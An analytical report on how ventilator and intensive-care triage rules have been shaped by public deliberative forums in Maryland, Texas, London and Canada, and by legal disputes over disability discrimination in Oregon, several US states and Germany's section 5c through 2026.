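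Savulescu, in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* (2025), applies the approach to allocating ventilators. The resulting flowchart has one compulsory step, giving priority to patients with the best chance of survival and the shortest expected time on the machine. If ten patients have an 80 percent chance with treatment and ten others have a 20 percent chance, treating the first ten saves about eight people instead of two. Later steps are optional, so a society can add a lottery or some weight for age. He chose the compulsory step because it had strong public support and seemed the least controversial, but he says he and his colleagues did not carry out the full process of fitting public values and theories together.

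Savulescu also writes that it is "not exactly clear" how to decide whether an intuition or a theory should give way when they conflict. This uncertainty matters most for disabled patients. The public in his group's surveys preferred to save non-disabled people, and some theories support this if disability lowers well-being. He argues that permanent unconsciousness should count against a patient but that blindness, deafness and paralysis probably should not, since people adapt and report being about as happy as others. He expects the many disabilities between these cases to remain a gray area. A panel whose members have lived with such a disability might draw the line differently from one whose members have only read the surveys.

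## What deliberative forums find

Most people in these surveys answered alone, in a few minutes, without hearing anyone else's reasons. In a deliberative forum, members of the public learn about a choice, question experts, discuss the choice in small groups and then state their views. A team led by Johns Hopkins University held a series of forums in Maryland before anyone drafted the rule that the forums would inform, so readers can compare what the participants said with what the drafters later wrote.

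### Fifteen forums in Maryland

Between May 2012 and May 2014, 324 people attended 15 half-day forums on who should get a ventilator in a severe influenza pandemic. Eight forums were for lay people and seven were for people who worked in health care or disaster response. The groups met separately so that lay people would not defer to the professionals. *Scarce Resource Allocation During Disasters* (Daugherty Biddison, Gwon and colleagues, 2018) describes how the organizers recruited in each of the state's five emergency management regions, using newspaper and radio advertisements, flyers, Craigslist, colleges, religious institutions and professional societies. Lay participants got a meal and a gift card worth $50 to $100.

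Participants received a background document in advance and sat in groups of five to nine with a trained facilitator. They considered six principles for choosing among patients:

- Surviving the current illness: patients with the best chance of getting through it come first.
- Living longest afterward: patients who would probably live the most years come first, taking their other illnesses into account.
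- Stages of life: patients who have lived through the fewest stages come first.
- Value to others: patients who could help in the pandemic, such as clinicians and vaccine workers, come first.
- First come, first served.
- A lottery.

They then discussed whether health workers should ever take a ventilator from one patient who needs it to survive and give it to another. Each group could put a question to a panel of experts, who were told to stick to facts. Before and after the discussion, participants filled in a survey on how often each principle should guide decisions, from "never" to "always."

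| Principle | Lay people answering "often" or "always" after discussion | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving the current illness | 69% | 77% |
| Living longest afterward | 50% | 74% |
| Value to others | 48% | 47% |
| Stages of life | 31% | 25% |
| First come, first served | 24% | 14% |
| Lottery | 2% | 10% |

The published results include these ratings only from after the discussion, so they can't show which principles gained or lost support during it.

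When asked which principle to use first, 35 percent of lay people chose surviving the current illness and 29 percent chose living longest. Among professionals, 23 percent chose survival and 55 percent chose living longest. The two groups combined put living longest first, by 38 percent to 31. But professionals made up about a third of those who answered, far more than their share of the population. If they had made up less than about 16 percent, survival would have ranked first. The combined ranking therefore depended on how many forums the organizers chose to hold for each group.

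Professionals were also more likely than lay people to think it was sometimes right to move a ventilator from one patient to another (79 percent compared with 58 percent after the discussion). About 245 people answered the question both before and after, and 122 of them changed their minds, though Daugherty Biddison and colleagues do not report in which direction. *Getting Real* (Elson, Gwon and colleagues, 2021), a review of Maryland's response to Covid-19, describes the change as a move toward acceptance by people who had recognized that reallocation would probably save more lives. That may be right, but if equal numbers moved each way, overall support would not have changed.

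Opinion also varied by race and age. After adjusting for age, sex and location, Black participants' odds of wanting to use expected years of life often or always were about a third of white participants' odds. Their odds of favoring first come, first served were more than twice those of white participants. People under 60 were more likely than older people to object to giving priority to people who had lived through fewer stages of life. Self-interest would predict the opposite, which is also what the online ventilator experiment found.

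Notes from the table discussions help explain the numbers. One lay participant saw no point in discussing first come, first served, because people without insurance would not get a ventilator anyway. Some people wanted prisoners to have lower priority, and some did not want patients from West Virginia or Pennsylvania to use Maryland's ventilators, so participants raised the boundary problem without being asked. Among those who favored value to others, some meant people who could help during the pandemic, and others meant people with the skills to rebuild society afterward.

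### What the drafters kept

In early 2015, clinicians, ethicists, public health lawyers and communication specialists met twice to turn the findings into recommendations. The resulting *Maryland Framework for the Allocation of Scarce Life-sustaining Medical Resources* (Daugherty-Biddison, Gwon and colleagues, 2017) sets out a points system. Each patient gets 1 to 4 points according to how badly their organs are failing, which predicts the risk of dying in hospital. A patient who will probably die within a year from another illness gets 3 more. Patients with the fewest points get priority.

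For example, a 52-year-old with 2 points would get a ventilator ahead of a 24-year-old with 3. If two patients have equal points, the one in the younger age band (0 to 49, 50 to 69, 70 to 84, or 85 and over) goes first. A 20-year-old and a 39-year-old with equal points are in the same band, so one is chosen at random.

This follows the forums in putting survival first and in combining several principles. It departs from them in other ways:

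- It leaves out value to others, although nearly half of the participants wanted to use it often or always. Elson and colleagues explain that the bioethics literature generally opposes giving frontline workers priority through a triage score.
- It reduces living longest to a single question, whether the patient is likely to die within a year. Daugherty-Biddison and colleagues wanted to avoid penalizing poor people and people of color, who have more chronic illness.
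- It recommends a lottery over first come, first served where possible, although participants liked the lottery least.

The drafters also allowed doctors to take ventilators away from patients, because otherwise the ventilators would go to whoever arrived first, leaving none for later patients. In response to the lay participants' discomfort, they urged caution and gave each patient a minimum trial period, unless the patient's condition collapses.

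Daugherty-Biddison and colleagues defend these departures by arguing that public opinion varies between populations and over time, so it can't by itself determine what ought to happen. Few people would want to write hostility to prisoners into a triage score. The change to living longest also protected a minority whose doubts the overall percentages would have hidden. But this defense means that experts in the working groups used their own values to decide which of the public's values to keep, and the participants could not vote on the result.

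### The framework in 2020

Funding delays held up the framework until August 2017, and the state did not adopt it. As Covid-19 spread in March 2020, four hospital systems began turning it into a working plan, and a fifth joined later. Together they ran about half of the state's hospitals. They shared drafts with the Governor's office and hoped he would require every hospital to follow the plan if rationing became necessary. Such an order would also have protected doctors from lawsuits for following the plan.

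The Governor decided to hold the plan back until it was needed. The Maryland Attorney General had already advised that a court would likely find that the Governor could adopt such criteria in a declared emergency, so legal power was probably not the obstacle. The state hospital association circulated a draft in May, but some hospitals never received it. The director of chaplaincy at one small hospital on the Eastern Shore had to search for guidance on what her staff should do if they ran out of equipment.

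Maryland got through the spring surge without rationing ventilators. The state had planned to add 6,700 beds in 40 days and had brought in more ventilators and staff. The framework influenced a plan that hospitals prepared but did not have to use, so no one knows how doctors or families would have responded to it.

Disability and civil rights advocates, who had not been prominent in the forums, also began to criticize the age tie-breaker and warn that the scoring could be biased. A patient with cerebral palsy or paralysis, for example, might score worse on brain function even though the condition was stable and had little to do with surviving Covid-19. Because no public body was responsible for the plan, the advocates had nowhere to send comments, and a volunteer ethics group had to arrange a meeting between them and the hospital systems. The state's network of hospital ethics committees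 later drew on the 2017 and 2020 versions for *Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in a Pandemic* (2022), which is still described in its subtitle as a "recommended framework."

### Would Texans choose the same?

In March 2018 members of the Maryland team repeated the exercise in Central Texas with 30 people, nearly half of them Hispanic. *Influence of Community and Culture in the Ethical Allocation* (Schoch-Spana, Brunson and colleagues, 2020) compares the results. Participants in Texas ranked the six principles in the same order as those in Maryland. The lottery again came last, and one participant asked, "Are we going to play bingo with my life?" In Texas, 87 percent wanted to use survival of the current illness often or always, compared with 71 percent in Maryland. In both states, about 62 or 63 percent accepted that doctors should sometimes reallocate a ventilator.

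Texans differed in how they talked, returning repeatedly to the family. Some thought doctors should consider whether a patient was a mother, and several said that relatives make medical decisions together, so doctors who dealt only with the patient would lose their trust. Schoch-Spana and colleagues connect this to *familismo*, a strong sense of family obligation that researchers associate with people of Mexican origin, and suggest that Texas might have to give family more weight than other states do.

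The evidence for this is weak. The sample was only 30 people and was not random. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points when opinion is evenly divided. The clearest statements about family came from a group of health professionals in San Antonio, who were partly describing their patients. Marylanders also spoke of giving up a ventilator for a grandchild.

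Still, the survey could not have detected the difference even with thousands of respondents, because none of its six principles mentioned family. Similar rankings in two states are therefore weak evidence that one state's rule would suit the other. A Texas official could reasonably start from Maryland's emphasis on survival, but would need to ask Texans what the six principles left out. How doctors explain a decision, and to whom, seems even less safe to borrow.

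### Age and survival during the pandemic

While the Maryland and Texas participants discussed an imaginary influenza, 22 residents of South East London discussed whether age should matter in Covid-19 triage. They met on Zoom for up to four two-hour workshops in August and September 2020, between the first two waves of the pandemic. *Should age matter in COVID-19 triage?* (Kuylen, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reports that they firmly rejected two reasons for favoring younger patients: that older people have already had a fair share of life, and that people in early and middle adulthood need time to finish projects such as raising children. To the second, participants answered that many people start new projects when they retire.

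The participants also preferred saving the most lives to saving the most years of life, since most agreed that "a life is a life." A few months earlier, Julian Savulescu and two colleagues had criticized English guidelines for considering a patient's chance of survival but not life expectancy. They argued that if the aim was to avoid indirect discrimination against the old, the guidelines had already failed, because old people were less likely to survive. Kuylen and colleagues think the participants had noticed a real difference between the two criteria. Life expectancy is tied to age almost by definition, whereas the chance of surviving depends on the disease. The participants, like John Harris, also saw no added value in saving a longer life.

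This view conflicts with the British surveys in which most people gave priority to younger patients and those with longer to live. Discussion is unlikely to explain the difference, because the Londoners rejected the arguments from age at the outset. The sample may explain more of it, since the researchers made an effort to include people over 60 and about half the participants were 50 or older. The participants had also just lived through a spring in which many old people died.

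Discussion had clearer effects on other questions. At first, treating everyone equally seemed the simplest and fairest approach, but participants began to worry that people with better access to hospitals would arrive first. They came to accept frailty as a sign of how likely a patient was to survive. They also proposed protecting the vulnerable, a principle that was not on the researchers' list. By "vulnerable", some meant the groups that the virus hit hardest, and others meant the sickest individuals. Some participants objected that helping the sickest could waste beds on patients who would die anyway. In the end, participants wanted teams of doctors to weigh equality, efficiency and vulnerability in each case, using non-binding guidelines.

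Canadian participants reached nearly the opposite conclusion about discretion. *Public perspectives on COVID-19 triage protocols for access to critical care* (Bouthillier, Farmer and colleagues, 2024) describes deliberations among 47 people from Ontario and Quebec in May and June 2022. Most supported giving intensive care to those likeliest to survive, with a lottery as a last resort. They disagreed about whether people who had refused vaccination should get lower priority and pregnant women higher priority. But they wanted the rules to be standard across each province, and many wanted governments to put them into policy or emergency legislation, partly to keep doctors' biases out. The Londoners had also worried about bias, but they trusted a team to correct it.

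### Samples, agendas and agreement

The people who can spend half a day or more discussing ventilators are not a cross-section of the public. In Maryland, 63 percent of the lay participants had a college degree and 63 percent were Democrats. The Dutch lockdown consultation reached 30,000 people, but they did not have to answer one another. Small forums can also make a subgroup's views look firmer than they are. In Seattle-area forums, Hispanic participants prioritized children and pregnant women much more often than others did, but only 17 people attended the Spanish-language meeting.

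Defenders reply that a forum is meant to find the range of reasons people have and does not need to measure how common each one is. The Maryland team stopped holding meetings when new ones no longer produced new themes. The defenders' reply is a good argument for using forums to collect reasons, but it means that nobody should treat the percentages as estimates of public opinion. It would be sensible to hold forums first and then ask a large random sample about the principles they uncover, such as vulnerability or family.

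The organizers' control over the agenda is a more serious problem. In each Canadian province, four experts spent a day teaching participants about triage protocols, and most participants then agreed that protocols were necessary. They might have thought so anyway, since surveys in several countries show similar support for saving the patients most likely to survive. But it is unclear whether the teaching influenced them, because no comparison group spent a day hearing the case for a lottery.

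Organizers also rule out some answers. Lay participants in Maryland first asked whether hospitals could get more ventilators or let patients share them, and the Canadians wanted more money for the health system. The Canadian researchers had to insist that participants assume no beds were left. This was necessary to get an answer about triage, but it meant treating extra capacity, which many people thought the government should provide, as an evasion. In 2020 Maryland's government did much of what these people wanted, and hospitals avoided rationing. Elson and colleagues approve of the extra capacity but argue that the state should still have planned in case it ran out.

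Participants and community groups can sometimes change the agenda. The Institute of Medicine's *Engaging the Public in Critical Disaster Planning and Decision Making* describes how organizers in King County, which includes Seattle, considered asking whether the federal government had a duty to build a data system for triage. Community organizations on the steering committee thought this question would interest nobody, so the organizers instead asked what worried people about equal access to lifesaving treatment. This suggests letting such groups help choose the questions before experts prepare their presentations.

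Participants may also agree because others at the table do. The 324 participants in Maryland sat in somewhere between 36 and 65 small groups. People in the same group heard the same arguments, so their answers are not 324 independent opinions. As precautions, the team did not ask the groups for a consensus and recorded each person's view in a survey. More than a third of participants still opposed reallocating ventilators or were unsure after hours of discussion, so any pressure to agree was not overwhelming. But the survey can't show whether the people who did change their minds heard a better argument or gave in to a more confident neighbor. Interviewing them afterward, as the team did with a few participants, could help distinguish the two.

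### Advice that officials can ignore

None of these forums could make binding decisions. Schoch-Spana and colleagues list the usual arguments against holding them: elected representatives already speak for the public, the subject may upset and confuse people, and participants may feel cheated if they can't see what difference they made. The Maryland experience gives some support to the last argument. People spent a Saturday helping to write a statewide rule, but the state did not publish one when the emergency came.

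Elson and colleagues maintain that listening to the public is worthwhile in itself and builds trust. They quote a similar assessment that Oregon's achievement in trying to ration public health insurance was to use public participation "to build public support." This defense is uneasy because a government could build support the same way for a policy it had already chosen. Meredith Li-Vollmer, who worked on the King County forums, warned other officials against doing that. She argued that people who are asked to weigh options at a meeting come to expect that their views will be considered, so officials must be open about how they will use those views.

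A forum can have some influence without the power to decide. Officials could extend Daniels and Sabin's publicity condition to the public's own advice by promising beforehand to publish a reply to each recommendation, with reasons for any they reject. The Maryland drafters partly did this when they explained why they would not count every year of life. But they did not mention in the framework how many participants had wanted to use the principle of value to others, and wrote only that social worth should not count.

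Forums also need to finish in time. Maryland took more than five years from its first meeting to a published framework, while the London workshops took three weeks. Officials could therefore consult a small forum during a lull in an epidemic, at least on a narrow question such as age, and publish their reply before the next wave.

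## How courts and governments have settled who decides

Maryland's hospitals could set aside what the forums had told them, but they had to obey the law against discrimination, as must any government that rations care. In three disputes since 1990, disabled people or doctors objected to a rationing rule, and a federal agency or a court had to decide whether the people who wrote the rule were allowed to write it.

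### Oregon's list of treatments

In 1987 Oregon stopped paying for most organ transplants under Medicaid, the joint federal and state insurance program for people on low incomes. That December a seven-year-old boy, Coby Howard, died of leukemia while his family was raising money for a bone marrow transplant. John Kitzhaber, an emergency doctor and president of the state senate, argued that legislators were already rationing care and should do it openly. Under a 1989 law, Medicaid would cover every Oregonian below the poverty line, but for a shorter list of treatments. A commission of five doctors, a nurse, a social worker and four members of the public would rank the treatments, and the legislature would fund as many as its budget allowed, starting from the top.

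The commission used community meetings and a telephone survey to learn the public's values. About 1,000 people came to the 47 meetings, but most of them worked in health care and few were on Medicaid. In the survey, 1,001 residents scored some 30 descriptions of symptoms and limitations, such as needing a wheelchair or a walker, from 0 (as bad as death) to 100 (good health).

Doctors then estimated how patients would fare with and without each treatment, and the commission ranked treatments by what was in effect their cost per quality-adjusted life-year, cheapest first. The first list, in 1990, had some strange results, such as ranking dental caps one place above surgery for ectopic pregnancy, which can kill the woman. A cap cost about $38 and brought a small improvement for four years, while the surgery cost about $4,000 and brought a large improvement for 48 years, so both came to just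 under $120 per quality-adjusted life-year.

The commissioners started again. In 1991 they sorted 709 pairs of conditions and treatments into 17 categories and ranked the categories by their own judgment, guided by the meetings. Treatments that saved people from a sudden fatal illness and restored them to full health came first. Treatments that saved them but left a lasting impairment came third, after maternity care. Within each category the telephone scores still affected the order, and the commissioners moved items by hand where the ranking looked wrong. The legislature agreed to fund the first 587 pairs on the list.

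Oregon needed federal permission to run Medicaid this way, and in August 1992 the health secretary, Louis Sullivan, refused it. His department concluded that the list was based in substantial part on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less than other people's, which would violate the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990. The department treated the telephone survey as important evidence of this because many respondents had rated conditions they had never had, and it believed their scores reflected stereotypes.

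Suppose two treatments each cost $10,000 and save a life for 20 years. The first restores full health, so it produces 20 quality-adjusted years at $500 each. The second leaves the patient in a wheelchair, a state the public scores at 60 out of 100, so it produces 12 quality-adjusted years at $833 each and ranks lower.

Oregon's defenders answered that the list ranked treatments, not individuals, so a wheelchair user with appendicitis had the same claim to surgery as anyone else. This is a good answer to the broadest form of the charge, but it doesn't help people whose treatment would leave them disabled. The priority of their treatment depended on how healthy strangers rated life with that disability, and patients often rate such a life higher, as they do life on dialysis.

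The commission dropped the survey scores and based its next ranking mainly on how likely a treatment was to prevent death, how likely it was to leave the patient without symptoms, and what it cost. In March 1993 the new Clinton administration approved the plan on condition that Oregon also drop the symptom criterion. The program opened in February 1994 and covered 565 of the 696 items.

Before 1992, the values in the list came from a thousand people surveyed by telephone and from eleven commissioners, who could overrule the public. The federal government then barred the commissioners from using the public's scores but did not supply another source of values. This gave the commissioners more discretion, because they still had to rank hundreds of treatments.

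### The ventilator complaints of 2020

When Covid-19 reached the United States, many states already had plans for rationing ventilators. Health officials and doctors had written most of these plans after earlier influenza scares, and few people outside hospitals had read them. In late March 2020, disability organizations read the plans and began filing complaints with the federal health department's Office for Civil Rights, which can act against states and hospitals that discriminate.

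Alabama's 2010 plan described people with severe or profound intellectual disability, and people with moderate to severe dementia, as unlikely candidates for a ventilator, whatever their chance of surviving. The complaint against Washington State was about guidance that hospitals should consider a patient's loss of energy, physical ability and cognition when deciding whom to move to palliative care. Tennessee's guidance excluded some people with advanced neuromuscular disease who needed help with daily tasks.

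On March 28 the office warned hospitals and states not to deny care because of stereotypes, judgments of a person's quality of life, or beliefs about the relative worth of disabled or older people. It settled with Alabama on April 8, about two weeks after the complaint. Alabama said newer guidelines had already replaced the 2010 plan. It agreed to remove the plan from its websites, to tell the public that the plan was no longer in force, and not to single out particular disabilities or set age cutoffs in future plans.

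Later settlements were more detailed. Pennsylvania dropped the parts of its scoring that automatically lowered the priority of people with certain conditions. Tennessee and Utah agreed to look at the risk of dying soon and to adjust the scoring where a stable disability would distort it. Maryland's advocates had raised this problem about cerebral palsy. Both states also agreed that hospitals should not take away a ventilator that a patient had brought from home. Tennessee also said that hospitals should not lower a patient's priority because a disability meant they needed more equipment or longer treatment. This would sometimes rule out the preference for short treatments in Julian Savulescu's flowchart.

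These were negotiated agreements, and no judge decided how far the law required them. The office had no power to write a state's plan. State officials and their medical advisers kept most of the decision, including whether to use a lottery and what to do when two patients had equal scores. But disabled people's organizations, which few states had consulted beforehand, could now get a criterion removed by complaining to the office. This let them block some values but gave them no share in choosing the rest. Because hospitals mostly avoided formal rationing of ventilators, nobody can say how many patients the changes would have saved.

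### Germany before its first ruling

Germany had no rationing law when the pandemic began. The German Interdisciplinary Association for Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine (DIVI) published recommendations on March 25, 2020, in consultation with seven other professional associations. Doctors were to choose patients by their chances of surviving the acute illness with intensive care. Serious additional illnesses and frailty counted as signs of poor chances. The recommendations were not binding, but hospitals widely referred to them, so for two and a half years the closest thing to a national rule came from doctors' organizations.

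Human Rights Watch's *German Court Orders Protection of People with Disabilities in Triage Decisions* (2022) recounts that nine people with disabilities or chronic illness filed a complaint with the Federal Constitutional Court in June 2020. They argued that the lack of federal triage rules left them at risk, and feared that doctors would interpret their impairments as additional illnesses or as frailty. They also argued that Parliament should decide, because only a parliamentary debate would give the people affected any influence and only a statute would give them criteria that a court could check.

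The judges refused an emergency order in July 2020, because they saw no specific risk at that time that hospitals would run out of beds. They gave their full answer on December 16, 2021, and published it twelve days later. (The case number is 1 BvR 1541/20. A later paper by the German Disability Council drops a digit and gives the date of publication as the date of the order.)

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Risks of disadvantages for persons with disabilities in triage situations* (2021) starts from a sentence in the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, that forbids disadvantaging anyone because of a disability. That sentence does not directly bind private hospitals and medical societies. But the judges held that it also obliges the state to protect disabled people from others, and that this general obligation becomes a specific duty to act when lives are at stake and people cannot protect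 themselves, as is the case for patients who need a ventilator.

Judges in such a case can find a breach only if the legislature has done nothing, or if its measures are clearly unsuitable or fall far short of their purpose. Here the legislature had done nothing about allocation, so the complainants won without the court having to say how much protection would be enough.

The evidence concerned a risk of discrimination, and none of the complainants had to show that a hospital had refused them a bed. Expert bodies told the court that doctors often misjudge disabled people's quality of life and rely on unconscious stereotypes, and the German Medical Association conceded that decisions in intensive care can involve "subjective elements." A review of research up to 2020 had found signs of discrimination in hospitals and called for further study. DIVI said that hospitals would often ration care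 on the spot without clear criteria, and that the legal uncertainty put an unbearable burden on doctors. Its admission seems to have weakened the case for leaving the matter to the medical profession more than any argument from the complainants could have.

The judges accepted DIVI's main criterion, the chance of surviving the acute illness, because using it does not involve judging what anyone's life is worth. They objected to choosing by how long patients would live afterward. They thought this would regularly push disabled people down the list, and that prejudice about their life expectancy would make it worse. For example, a woman with a muscle disease might have a 70 percent chance of surviving pneumonia and then live ten years, while a man might have a 60 percent chance and then live 40. DIVI's criterion would favor her, but a doctor who counted expected years would favor him, because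 he would have 24 and she would have 7.

DIVI's text made this slip possible. It mentioned frailty without defining it, and referred to a scale that researchers had developed for other purposes. Anyone who needs daily help may look frail on that scale. A press release in April 2020 had also mentioned shortened life expectancy as a factor, though DIVI corrected that impression in July.

The court told the legislature to act as soon as possible but let it choose how. It could write criteria into law, require several people to make each decision, demand written records, or improve training. The judges wrote that human dignity forbids weighing one life against another but does not prevent Parliament from setting criteria for scarce treatment. The ruling therefore transferred the final say from the medical societies to elected representatives, within a constitutional limit. It gave them less freedom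 over the criterion itself, because the judges also said that disabled patients would get the treatment they need only if doctors looked solely at short-term survival.

### The law of 2022

Germany's parliament responded with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act, in force from December 2022. The Library of Congress article *Germany* describes its rules. Doctors could consider only a patient's current and short-term probability of survival, not disability, age or frailty. Once a patient had an intensive care bed or a ventilator, no one could take it away for somebody else. Two doctors with at least two years' experience in intensive care had to examine the patients independently and agree. These rules applied only if an infectious disease had at least partly caused the shortage.

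BR's *Triage-Gesetz für Pandemien beschlossen*, a report by the Bavarian public broadcaster, describes several objections raised during the debate in the Bundestag, the lower house of the federal parliament. Christian Democrats asked why the rule should cover epidemics but not wars, terrorist attacks or natural disasters. One of them, Hubert Hüppe, said that associations of disabled people and of doctors had too little part in writing it, and that the governing parties should have let their members vote by conscience. The far-right AfD said the law expressed distrust of doctors.

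Eugen Brysch, of a patients' rights foundation, welcomed the law but said the people it was meant to protect would still lose out in practice, because patients who are old, disabled or have several illnesses always have lower chances of successful treatment. That is true of many such patients but not all, since paralysis or blindness need not make pneumonia more deadly. Still, the law only stopped doctors from using disability as a reason, and did not give disabled patients an equal chance of a bed.

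The ban on moving a ventilator caused the sharpest disagreement. Suppose a patient with a 20 percent chance of survival is on the last ventilator, and another arrives with an 80 percent chance. If both will die without it, moving the ventilator raises the expected number of survivors from 0.2 to 0.8. DIVI had wanted doctors to compare everyone who needed intensive care, including patients already receiving it, much as Maryland's drafters did. German lawmakers gave more weight to the patient already being treated. A person who knows that the hospital may stop her treatment whenever someone healthier arrives has reason to fear every new admission, and disabled people would have that fear more often than most. But a ban gives an advantage to whoever arrives first, as Maryland's drafters had seen.

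So between 2022 and 2025 the values in force were those of a parliamentary majority, within the limit the court had set. Disabled people had won the case that led to the law, but if Hüppe was right, they probably had little influence on its wording.

### The doctors' case

Fourteen doctors challenged section 5c with the support of the Marburger Bund, the hospital doctors' union. The Bremen medical chamber's statement *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert* (2025) mentions two from Bremerhaven who worked in emergency medicine and intensive care. The doctors argued that Parliament had interfered with their freedom to practice their profession, and with their freedom of conscience where the rule might force them to act against their own judgment. One of their main objections was to the ban on reallocation.

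The argument from conscience failed. According to the Library of Congress article, the judges thought that treatment decisions could in principle affect a doctor's conscience, but these doctors had described their work only in general terms, without identifying a particular decision.

The argument about professional freedom succeeded because the court found no federal power that covered triage. The Basic Law protects a doctor's choice of a suitable treatment and of how to carry it out, and parliament may restrict that choice only through a valid law. In Germany, the 16 states make the law unless the constitution gives a subject to the federation. The federation may pass laws to fight infectious diseases, but the court did not count triage as part of that power. The Disability Council's April 2026 paper, *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des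 Bundesverfassungsgerichts*, summarizes the court's reasoning that choosing between patients when the beds have run out deals with the consequences of an epidemic and does not stop an infection from spreading.

The court issued this order on September 23, 2025, and published it on November 4. Two of the eight judges dissented from the decision to void the rule. *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), the official notice in the federal law gazette (Bundesgesetzblatt), records that section 5c is incompatible with the freedom of occupation and void. The voiding is retroactive, so legally the section never existed.

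The judges did not rule on whether the content of section 5c was constitutional, because they found that the federation lacked the power to enact it. They left at least three questions open: whether short-term survival may be the only criterion, whether a law may forbid doctors to reallocate a ventilator, and how much professional freedom must give way to protect disabled patients. The 2021 order still stands, so Germany's legislators have a duty to protect disabled people in a shortage, but no law currently does so.

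The court said in the same order that the states could each pass rules like section 5c, and it pointed to a possible federal route through the law on contracts between doctors and patients. *Besser spät als nie* (2025), an editorial in Hessisches Ärzteblatt, the journal of Hesse's doctors, welcomed the result, arguing that triage "can never" be a matter for a statute and always needs a judgment of the individual case. The court did not hold this.

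The ruling may also have given doctors less freedom than the editorial suggested. Heuking's *Federal Constitutional Court overturns triage regulation of the Infection Protection Act* (2025), a law firm's note, warns of consequences for criminal liability. Section 5c had at least set out what doctors could lawfully do in an epidemic. Without it they must rely on general criminal law, and the German Ethics Council had advised in March 2020 that it is unlawful to stop treatment a patient still needs in order to save someone else. A doctor who takes a ventilator from a patient who still needs it might therefore face prosecution under laws that were not written for shortages.

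### What disabled people's organizations now want

The Disability Council, an alliance of Germany's main disability organizations, called the ruling a disastrous signal. It reported a fear that disabled people's treatment in an emergency would depend on where they live (Deutscher Behindertenrat, *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts zu Triage-Regelungen ist ein fatales Signal*, 2025). Two days after the ruling appeared, the federal and state commissioners for disabled people made a similar point and urged the states to agree on uniform rules at once (Beauftragte von Bund und Ländern für die Belange von Menschen mit Behinderungen, *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts*, 2025).

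In its paper of April 22, 2026, the Council demands that governments first try to prevent triage by paying hospitals to keep beds free and by moving patients across state borders. It also demands that no one ration intensive care until the authorities have formally declared that the health system has collapsed. If rationing becomes necessary, the Council wants the law to set limits within which doctors make the final decision. It says parliaments should not leave those limits to medical societies, because protecting people from discrimination "is not within medical competence" (translated from German).

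| | DIVI's recommendations | Section 5c | The Council's demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to choose | Best chance of surviving the acute illness | Current and short-term chance of survival | A real chance of survival, with no ranking among those who have one |
| Frailty | A sign of poor prospects | Excluded | Excluded, along with frailty scales |
| Taking a ventilator from one patient for another | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden while treatment still makes medical sense |
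| Legal force | None | Binding in shortages that an infectious disease helped cause | Binding and the same in every state |

The first row shows the largest change. Under section 5c, doctors compared patients' chances of surviving and chose the patient with the better chance. The Council would let them ask only whether each patient has a real prospect of surviving. It would forbid any comparison among those who do, because it thinks comparing them would let in prejudice. But the paper does not say how a doctor should then choose among them.

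If the answer is a lottery, the number of additional deaths is easy to estimate. If there are ten beds for ten patients with an 80 percent chance of survival and ten with a 30 percent chance, and nobody survives without a bed, choosing by chance of survival saves eight people on average and a lottery saves 5.5. The Council could reply that a difference between 80 and 30 percent is rarely so clear at a bedside, and that doctors' estimates are least reliable for the patients it represents. With chances of 60 and 50 percent, a lottery would save only half a life fewer per ten beds, and biased estimates might eliminate even that difference. The demand is therefore much easier to defend when differences in survival chances are small, but the paper does not distinguish small differences from large ones.

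Other demands concern who takes part. Each hospital should have a trained representative who speaks for disabled patients when doctors ration care. Nurses and doctors from outside the case should join the decision, and staff should record the reasons in writing. When legislators draft the new law, they should involve disabled people's organizations at least as much as the medical societies. The strongest argument for including disabled people in Germany is the history of the rule. The medical societies wrote the first version alone, and the court later found that it carried risks which disabled people had noticed and the societies had not removed.

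It is harder to say whether disabled people should have more influence than other patients whom the rules could harm. A 30-year-old without a disability could also die because of a reallocation rule, and he has no organization to represent him. The court told Parliament in 2021 that it must also protect other patients' lives.

### Sixteen states and no rule

The states have moved slowly. On November 24, 2025, Berlin's government answered a legislator's question about when it would present a bill. It gave no date and said it would work toward a rule coordinated among all the states (Senat von Berlin, 2025).

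The state health ministers took up the subject at their conference in Hannover on June 10 and 11, 2026. Gesundheitsministerkonferenz's *Öffentliche Ergebnisniederschrift* (2026), the public minutes, records the result under item 7.23. The agenda had listed all the states as sponsors of the motion, but the minutes list fourteen, without Bavaria and Baden-Württemberg. Nobody voted against the motion. The ministers agreed that there must be a statute that protects disabled people from discrimination and gives doctors legal certainty.

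They did not agree on what it should say or who should pass it. Instead they decided that Lower Saxony, which held the chair, would commission a legal opinion, with the states sharing the cost by a standing formula. The opinion is to cover whether the states' options fit the constitution and the court's rulings or whether a federal law is necessary, what the statute must contain at a minimum, and how the text might read. The court had said seven months earlier that the federation lacked the power, but a federal law was still possible because the court had mentioned contract law as a federal route, and Parliament could also amend the Basic Law.

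No state appears to have enacted a triage law by early October 2026, and one is unlikely before the opinion is ready. A doctor who ran out of beds this winter would have to rely on DIVI's recommendations, a constitutional ruling addressed to legislators, and the general criminal law. In practice, doctors would decide most cases by their profession's values, which is roughly where Germany stood in the spring of 2020.

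Separate state laws could also cause problems when patients are moved between states. Under the system Germany used in the pandemic, a full hospital in Saxony might fly a patient to Hamburg. If Saxony banned reallocation and Hamburg allowed it, the patient could lose that protection by being transferred. The states could avoid this by all passing the same text, as both the Council and the Berlin government want, and voters in each state could still hold their own parliament accountable for the law.

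### What a ruling can settle

The objection that voided section 5c would not have applied if the 16 states had each passed the same text. The rule would have been as fair to disabled patients, and placed the same burden on others, as when the Bundestag passed it. The 2025 order therefore established who may legislate on triage in Germany. It is not evidence that doctors' values are better than Parliament's, or that a state's voters would choose more wisely than the nation's.

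The American cases depended on legal powers in the same way. Federal officials could stop Oregon's plan because the state needed their permission to use Medicaid money in a new way. They could press Alabama because Congress had passed disability laws that bind the states. The German federation had no comparable power over triage. The two countries' constitutions had mostly fixed this difference before modern ventilators existed.

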